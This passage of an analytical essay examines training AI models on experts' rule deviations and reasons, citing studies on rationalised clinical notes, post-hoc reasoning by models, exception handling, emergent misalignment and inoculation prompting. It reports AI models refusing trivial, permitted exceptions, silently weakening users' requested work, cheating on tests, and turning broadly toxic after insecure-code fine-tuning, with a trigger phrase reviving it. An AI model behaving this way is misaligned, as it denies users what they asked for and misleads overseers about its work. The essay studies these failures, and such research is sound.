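Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that this went too far. Nisbett and Wilson often detected an influence by comparing groups of people under different conditions. Someone in only one group can't make that comparison, but she may still know a good deal about how she decided. Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) draws a distinction that is more useful here. It argues that people can report fairly reliably what they are attending to at the time, but are much less reliable when asked later to explain why they did something.

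Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, similarly treats people's explanations of their decisions as evidence whose weight depends on how researchers obtained it. The paper cites a 2005 experiment in which people chose between two options and the experimenters secretly swapped their choice for the other option. Many participants then gave convincing reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

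On Ericsson and Simon's account, we can probably trust the doctor who says she held off on the anticoagulant because of the ibuprofen, since she had it in mind when she decided. But a bail judge who detains a man because another defendant has just committed a violent crime may not know that the other case influenced her, and will probably point to something in the man's own file.

A stated reason can sometimes be checked against what the expert did next. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides of warnings about dangerous drug combinations at practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals. The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended". In 121 cases where doctors gave this reason and reviewers found the override appropriate, only 43 patients (35.5%) were monitored. Some of the other doctors may have meant to monitor and forgotten,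 and the researchers had deliberately picked the clinicians who overrode most often. Still, if a model learned from these records that monitoring makes a risky combination acceptable, many of its examples would be cases where nobody monitored the patient.

### Notes that defend a decision

Doctors also know that colleagues, insurers and perhaps lawyers may read their notes, which gives them a motive to record the facts that support what they did. In *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?*, Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney (2021) studied 34 British family doctors who saw actors playing patients, so the researchers knew every symptom each patient could report. When the doctors used their ordinary software, 71% of the items they recorded fitted the diagnosis they gave, compared with 63% when they used software that suggested other diagnoses and made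 symptoms quicker to enter.

The researchers suggest that doctors who write their notes after the consultation tend to remember whatever supports their conclusion, and that some may want to protect it from challenge. The experiment didn't test these explanations separately. The doctors may also have asked fewer questions about other illnesses, and a note that leaves out irrelevant symptoms isn't dishonest. But if a doctor withholds a drug and records the patient's bruises but not his steady walk, a reviewer will see a stronger case for the deviation than the doctor did.

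Some notes describe questions and examinations that may not have happened. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow trainee emergency doctors through 180 consultations. The observers could confirm only 38.5% of the groups of symptoms the doctors recorded asking about, and 53.2% of the parts of the body they recorded examining. The observers may have missed some quick checks, but a developer still shouldn't assume that a doctor knew a fact just because it appears in her note.

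If the log timestamps each entry, he can give more weight to reasons the expert entered before she knew the outcome. A reason that first appears after the patient's stroke is much more likely to be a defence.

### Reasons written by a language model

Experts rarely write down their reasons, and a developer who has a language model supply them may get a convincing explanation that misses the real one. Given the man's record, which shows that his doctor withheld the anticoagulant, the model could write a paragraph about the risk of bleeding at 76 that might convince a cardiologist. But the record doesn't mention the ibuprofen, so the model can't take it into account, and it would write much the same paragraph if the doctor had simply forgotten the anticoagulant.

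Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied a related practice, in which a model sees a question and its answer and writes reasoning to connect them. Developers use this reasoning to train other models, which then have to find answers without seeing them first. The researchers measured how much the writing depended on the known answer in three ways:

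- how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning
- how much more certain the model is of each next word when it can see the answer
- how much easier the answer is to predict from the reasoning than from the question alone

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the overlap in words, from 41.9 to 40.2 on the paper's scale, but raised the second measure from 47.5 to 52.5, so the reasoning looked more independent while depending more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, though their measurements don't show that the same process occurs in a model. It worked better to have the model first outline abstract steps, such as planning, retrieving facts and drawing an inference, and then write the reasoning from the outline. The first two measures fell to 30.3 and 33.3.

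An outline can't supply a fact that is missing from the log, so it doesn't solve the developer's problem. Hiding the doctor's decision and asking the model whether to give the drug may be more useful. If the model recommends withholding the drug and cites a fact in the record, the doctor may have had the same reason. If it recommends giving the drug, either the doctor knew something that isn't in the record, she made a mistake, or the model missed something.

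### Testing a proposed reason

Wang distinguishes predicting a decision, giving a plausible account of it, and explaining it. A program that predicts choices from patterns in the data and another that writes fluent reasons for them can together do the first two without explaining the decision. Asking reviewers whether a reason sounds plausible therefore won't show whether it is the real one. The paper proposes several kinds of test that a developer could adapt to logged deviations.

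One test is to swap the decision. The developer tells the model that the doctor prescribed the anticoagulant, when she withheld it, and asks for her reason. If the model's explanation for prescribing the drug is as convincing as its explanation for withholding it, the model can justify either choice, and neither explanation is much evidence of what the doctor was thinking.

Another check is whether the reason predicts what the expert does in new cases. Suppose a doctor is thought to withhold a drug from patients because they are frail. A nurse separately records that 20 of the doctor's next 100 patients are frail, and the doctor withholds the drug from 15 of the 100. If 13 of those 15 are frail, the reason has passed a serious test. If only 3 are, she withholds the drug from 15% of frail patients and 15% of the rest, so frailty doesn't seem to affect her decisions.

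A reason can pass this test and still be wrong. If frail patients also tend to be older, a doctor who goes only by age will appear to be responding to frailty. The developer should therefore look at cases where age and frailty don't go together, such as frail patients of 60 and fit ones of 85. He could also show the doctor two versions of a case that differ only in the patient's frailty, though she may answer in whatever way fits the reason she has already given.

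The reason may also imply a later action, as with the promises to monitor patients in Slight's study. If the doctor was waiting for the man to come off ibuprofen, she would probably see him again within weeks and order the anticoagulant then. The log would contain both the visit and the order, so this check takes almost no effort.

Wang also suggests testing a method on simulated decision-makers whose reasons the researcher already knows. A developer could do something similar with real slips, such as orders that a doctor cancels and corrects a few minutes later. The developer would show the model only the mistaken order and ask why the doctor made it. If the model writes a persuasive medical reason for such a mistake, the reasons it writes for other deviations can't count as evidence that those deviations were justified.

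## Training on the decision together with its reason

A developer who has collected reasons that pass these tests can add them to the training examples. For a refund that the rules forbid, the target output would be "Yes, because the shirt was already torn when it arrived" instead of just "Yes". The developer hopes the model will learn when to make an exception, not only how often people make one.

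DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, trained models on exceptions that ordinary people said they would make, together with their reasons. They also trained models on the same people's answers without the reasons, so their results show what the reasons added.

### Flour for a birthday cake

The researchers wrote ten short scenarios, each with a policy and a request that breaks it. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has told you to pay no more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs more. The researchers set its price at six levels, from $25 down to $10.01. Other scenarios involve a bank's minimum credit score, a professor's deadline, a pizza chain's delivery radius and an airline ticket that the passenger can't change.

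In December 2024, the researchers gave the scenarios to 303 Americans on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each person saw all ten scenarios, each at one randomly chosen level, and for each one answered yes or no and then explained the answer. The researchers asked 13 language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta the same questions.

Most people would buy the flour at $10.01 (92.3%), give food stamps to a family whose income was one dollar over the limit (79.1%), and accept the return of a shirt that had arrived torn, although the policy required returns to be in their original condition (72.7%). Their answers also depended on how far a request broke the rule. Most (59.6%) would deliver a pizza a hundredth of a mile outside the delivery radius, but 90.6% refused to deliver one 15 miles outside it.

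The models usually refused, however small the violation. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, than Anthropic's in 58, than Meta's in 55 and than Google's in 48.

Prompting the models to reason about ethics hardly helped. When GPT-4o was prompted to judge by consequences, its output included the argument that spending an extra cent could upset the friend and damage trust. When it was prompted to judge by duty, its output cited a duty not to spend the cent. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini work through a series of moral reasoning steps before it answered. Across the 60 combinations, these steps reduced the average difference between the model's refusal rate and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

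Some of the refusals are more reasonable than they look. GPT-4o also suggested telling the friend about the price, which is what many shoppers would do if they had a phone. The friend might have a reason for the limit that she didn't mention. But the study allowed only a yes or a no, so a model couldn't get credit for proposing to ask her.

### Answers with and without explanations

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's responses, with a separate model for each scenario. They trained some models on yes-or-no answers alone and others on the answer followed by the person's explanation. The answer and explanation together averaged about 18 words.

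| Training | GPT-4o's gap from people, in points | Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap from people, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |

Explanations did better than bare answers in only one of the two models, GPT-4o, but they did so with far fewer examples. The researchers used 50 explanations per scenario, compared with 303 bare answers. However, OpenAI's platform rejected many of their training sets, apparently because it flagged some examples as breaking its usage policies. That left four scenarios for the bare answers and five for the explanations, so the two figures don't cover quite the same cases.

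The comparison is cleaner for Gemini, which learned from all 303 people in all ten scenarios both times, and the bare answers did somewhat better. The paper's abstract calls explanations critical for alignment with human judgement, which overstates these results. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that more bare answers can make up for missing explanations. But GPT-4o also had 303 bare answers per scenario and still ended up 29.3 points away from people, so the difference must come partly from the models or from how each company's fine-tuning works.

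It is also unclear how the explanations helped GPT-4o. Each training example began with "Yes" or "No" and gave the reason afterwards, and the researchers scored only the first word of the model's response. Learning to produce the explanations must therefore have changed how the model judged the request before it wrote anything, since it didn't write out its reasoning before answering. The participants also explained their answers only after giving them, so some of their explanations may have been rationalisations.

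The gap measures how closely a model matches the spread of human opinion, not how good its decisions are. About 40% of people refused to deliver the pizza just outside the radius. A model that always delivered it would agree with the majority and still have a gap of about 40 points. To score perfectly, it would have to refuse 40% of identical orders, which a pizza chain wouldn't want. Chance also adds to the gap because only about 50 people answered each question at each level. Even a model that matched the whole population exactly would show a gap of about 5 points.

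The participants were laypeople who faced no consequences for being wrong. A welfare counsellor who hands out food stamps above the income limit might lose her job, and a loan officer has seen what happens to borrowers with low credit scores. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow policy more closely. They expect their method to work with specialists' judgements too, but didn't test this. The study therefore shows that fine-tuning can make a model about as flexible as the public, but it can't establish whether the public's exceptions were justified.

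### New scenarios and newer models

A developer can't collect reasons for every rule, so it matters whether a model that has learned to make exceptions to one rule handles other rules sensibly. The researchers took each model trained on explanations and tested it in the nine scenarios it hadn't seen. The average gap was 23.6 points for GPT-4o, compared with 42.6 without training. For Gemini it was 15.8 points.

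Gemini thus did better on new scenarios than on the ones it had trained on, where the gap was 21.9. This is odd if the explanations taught it how to handle a particular kind of request. The result for new scenarios pools models trained on different scenarios, so some of their quirks may have cancelled out, as they did when Goldberg averaged his psychologists' ratings. The researchers add that what Gemini models learned from bare answers also carried over to new scenarios, so explanations don't seem necessary for this.

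To test whether the models had simply become more lenient about everything, the researchers shuffled the levels, comparing, for example, a model's refusals at $10.01 with people's refusals at $20. The models matched people better with the levels in their true order than in any shuffled order, so they had learned something about which violations are serious.

Transfer between scenarios could also do harm. A company that trains a model to be reasonable about returned shirts may not want it to become more lenient about credit scores. In most of the ten scenarios, people were willing to bend the rule at least when the violation was small, so a general shift towards leniency would bring a model's decisions closer to theirs. A better test of whether the model had learned when to stick to a rule would use one that people would never bend, such as a limit on the dose of a dangerous drug.

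The models in this study are now old, and at least some newer ones have the opposite fault. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 recent models on 145 clear, lawful work requests, such as drafting payment terms that two parties had already negotiated. It measured how often a model weakened or altered what the user had asked for without saying so. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and its Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. The two Claude models did this most often in legal work, at 70.8%.

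AlShikh's results show that rigidity is no longer the only concern, although he wasn't repeating the earlier experiment, and a model that softens a contract might still refuse to buy the flour. The models may sometimes have had a good reason for a change, such as a legal risk in the wording, but a user who doesn't know about the change can't judge whether it was justified. When he challenged the Claude models on 65 of these changes, they admitted in about three quarters of cases that they had substituted their own judgement.

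In a log full of unexplained deviations, the expert repeatedly gets an instruction and does something else without comment. Adding the reason to the output would at least give the model examples of saying that it is making an exception, and why.

### Facts in the input, reasons in the output

In the flour study, people and models saw the same facts. The prompt said that the shirt had arrived torn, so an explanation could only show the model how much weight to give that fact. An expert's reason often includes a fact that isn't in the log, and where the developer puts that fact matters a great deal.

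Of the 100 patients with atrial fibrillation and identical records, eight were taking ibuprofen that nobody had recorded. If the doctors later explain those eight decisions, the developer could make "Withhold the anticoagulant, because he takes ibuprofen every day" the wanted output but keep the old record, which doesn't mention ibuprofen, as the input. Training would then teach the model to invent this medical history for about 8% of patients with such records, whatever they actually take. If the system picks its outputs in proportion to their probabilities, it will say this about roughly eight of the next 100 such patients, and on average fewer than one of those eight will be taking ibuprofen.

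The developer should instead split the doctor's reason in two. The mention of ibuprofen belongs in the input, with the rest of the patient's record. The output can then explain why ibuprofen is a reason to wait. A model trained on such examples could learn to withhold the drug from patients whose records mention ibuprofen.

This helps future patients only if their records mention it too. The developer could also write examples in which the model asks which painkillers the patient takes before recommending anything. She would know to write these only because a doctor had told her what was missing from the log.

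### The same code for a different reason

A model can learn something much broader from a set of examples than the developer meant to teach. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on code that contained security holes. According to a summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic answers to general questions. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

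The effect did not appear when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational. The code was insecure either way, so the apparent reason for writing it seems to have made the difference. A programmer who gives an unsuspecting user insecure code is careless or malicious, and training on such examples may make a model behave more like a careless or malicious person in general. A programmer who writes the same code for a security lesson is doing what the user wants, so training on those examples would not encourage that behavior.

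In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) use a similar effect on purpose. Suppose a developer's training data contain programs that cheat by working only on the tests they come with. She can't practically remove them, so she changes their prompts to ask for programs that work only on those tests. A model trained on the altered examples is less likely to cheat on ordinary requests, and it still learns most of the useful skills in the data.

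The way training penalises errors may explain why this works. With the usual penalty, −log p, an example pushes up the model's score for the wanted output in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that output. If a model gives a cheating program a probability of 20% after an ordinary prompt, the push is 0.8. If an explicit request for cheating raises the probability to 80%, the push is only 0.2, so the example changes the model much less. Wichers and colleagues also found that a prompt protects better the more strongly it brings out the bad behaviour before training, which fits this explanation.

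The protection is incomplete, though. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". (A system prompt is a standing instruction the model receives before the user's message.) The trained models still misbehaved under several system prompts, including a harmless one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that restoring the phrase from training, or something close to it, can bring the bad behaviour back. In these cases the training had tied the behaviour to certain prompts without removing it.

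### What unexplained deviations might teach

If the same thing happens with expert records, including a deviation without its reason could do more harm than leaving it out. A model could attribute an unexplained forbidden refund to an agent who doesn't care about policies, one who is kind to customers, or one who knows that the company sent out a faulty batch. The example supports all three readings equally. If the input includes the notice about the faulty batch and the output states that the shirt came from it, the example mainly supports the third.

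This is an inference from experiments on code and cheating, which don't show that it happens with professional deviations. There are reasons to expect a weaker effect there. Insecure code harms the person who asked for it, whereas most experts who break a rule are trying to help someone. A model trained on a lot of text about good doctors and helpful shop assistants may also generalize as if the motive were decent when the example doesn't give one. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on deviations with their reasons and another on the same deviations without them, then comparing the two on policies unrelated to refunds or medicine.

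The experiments also test the effect of the apparent reason, which doesn't have to be the true one. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request to the input that nobody made. She could do the same for deviations she can't explain, by adding a line such as "Ignore the refund policy in this case". The model could then learn the agent's tone and knowledge of the products without learning to ignore policies. But it would not learn when an exception is justified, because in its examples the agent breaks the policy whenever it is told to.

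This would also create a weakness. If a phrase like the one in training can bring the behaviour back, a customer who types "please ignore the policy just this once" might get his refund. The developer would have to check for this before letting the public use the model.

Inventing good reasons for the deviations would be even riskier. If an agent granted a refund by mistake and a language model supplies a plausible justification, the example presents the mistake as sound practice and includes an argument for repeating it, even if it may no longer suggest that agents ignore policies.

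Training on strict compliance may also have side effects. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. They fear that a model trained to follow this rule even when it didn't serve the person might come to see itself as caring more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. They present this as their current understanding of how training works, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, a developer who filters out every deviation would be training on many refusals like the one the customer with the torn shirt would get, and these may teach more than respect for policy.

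### What developers say about rules and judgement

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, but they take different approaches. Anthropic prefers to cultivate good values and judgement, and to explain the rules it does impose. Askell and colleagues argue that rules often fail to cover a situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. They compare Claude to a senior professional whom an employer trusts to use judgement instead of a checklist.

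Seniority was a poor guide to skill among both clinicians and bail judges, which makes that comparison less reassuring. People would have to judge from a model's results whether to trust it, separately for each kind of task.

Askell and colleagues see advantages in rules, which are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get round. They think firm rules make most sense when mistakes could do serious harm, when the model's judgement may not be sound enough, or when people would exploit its flexibility. The constitution also lists a few things that Claude must never do.

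OpenAI puts more weight on explicit instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that OpenAI's rulebook ranks instructions by who gave them, with OpenAI above developers and developers above users. Developers and users can't override a small set of hard rules, mostly against serious harm and lawbreaking, but they can change most of the others, which are defaults. OpenAI wants its models to follow this chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case.

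One of OpenAI's arguments closely matches the problem of private information. A model can rely only on what appears in the conversation, which rarely includes the user's full situation or the safeguards that exist elsewhere. A bank's model, for example, has no information on whether a human will check the loan afterwards. A rule can make up for some of this missing information if its writers knew more about the usual case than the conversation shows. OpenAI also argues that greater intelligence won't settle disputes about values, and that people need a public text to argue over. It accepts that explicit rules will never cover everything that matters.

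OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five core values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models should understand what people want instead of following instructions word for word. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says this should let them use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

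A gap in the instructions is easier to handle than an instruction that covers the case but leads to a bad result. The friend's $10 limit, for example, plainly rules out flour at $10.01. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new Spec's guidance on conflicts like this. According to that guidance, a model that follows instructions only literally fails where people most need it, but one that "privately decides" what someone really wants takes the decision away from that person. The model should instead point out whatever the user may have overlooked and let the user choose. Here, it would tell the friend about the extra cent, as GPT-4o suggested.

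Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's new Spec is still a set of rules for action, while Anthropic emphasises character, and that this difference has, if anything, grown. In everyday work the two approaches may require much the same behaviour. Anthropic's constitution says that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should fix it the user's way. The silent changes AlShikh counted go against that. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec either.

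These documents therefore show what developers are aiming for, but not which approach produces better behaviour. They do agree that a model with doubts about an instruction should usually voice them. This matters for expert records because a log shows only that the agent paid the refund. If she first rang her manager for permission, the developer needs to include the call, or the model will learn to skip it.

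### When to insist on the rule

The case for strict compliance is strongest when a wrong exception costs much more than a right one gains. Suppose a model is right in a share p of the exceptions it makes. Each right exception gains 1, and each wrong one loses L. Making exceptions does more good than harm only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × L, or L < p / (1 − p)

A model that is right 95% of the time should therefore stick to the rule if a wrong exception does more than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. If it is right 99% of the time, the limit is 99 times. An exception to deliver a pizza slightly too far away would fall far below these limits, but an exception to the maximum dose of a dangerous drug could easily exceed them.

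The same formula can also favor breaking the rule. In the traffic scenario, someone has fainted on the pavement and yours is the only other car on the road, so 83.3% of people would drive through the red light to help. When the road is clear and helping could save a life, the benefit of a justified exception is far greater than the likely harm of a mistaken one. A developer who insists on strict compliance because mistakes are harmful must also count the mistakes that compliance causes.

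Exceptions can also become more expensive once people know about them. Suppose 50 of a shop's customers receive a torn shirt each month. Refusing to refund an honest customer costs the shop $60 in future sales, so a strict policy of refusing everyone costs $3,000 a month. Paying a false claim costs $20. A model that refunds anyone who says the shirt arrived torn will do better at first, but customers may share the wording that works. Once more than 150 customers a month make false claims, the exception costs more than the strict policy did.

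A human agent who grants the same exception faces less of this risk, because she deals with a limited number of customers and may get suspicious if she hears the same story ten times in a week. A model that handles each conversation separately can't notice the repetition. So an expert's deviation may have been justified when she made it but still be a bad one to copy into a system that thousands of people can test. Schauer's distinction between the person who decides and the designer of the system is especially relevant here.

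DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strict compliance may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. But they argue that in scenarios like theirs, the person making the request bears much of the burden of a refusal. The customer with the torn shirt has done nothing wrong, yet he loses out under a policy that protects the shop from other people's dishonesty.

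A shop can often guard against exploitation without refusing everyone by requiring evidence beyond the customer's word, such as a photograph taken on delivery or a courier's damage report. If an expert's reason for an exception rests on a fact as easy to verify as Meehl's broken leg, a model can check that fact before making the same exception. The model should pass the request to a person if the expert's reason was that the customer sounded honest.

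The shop could also change the policy. If agents keep refunding shirts that arrived torn and citing the damage as the reason, it can add "unless the shirt was damaged on arrival" to the rule. The refund is then no longer a deviation, and even a model that follows rules to the letter will pay it. This works for exceptions common enough for someone to notice a pattern. Rare cases still need either a model that can judge them or a person with time to review them, and the driver at the red light can't wait for a review.
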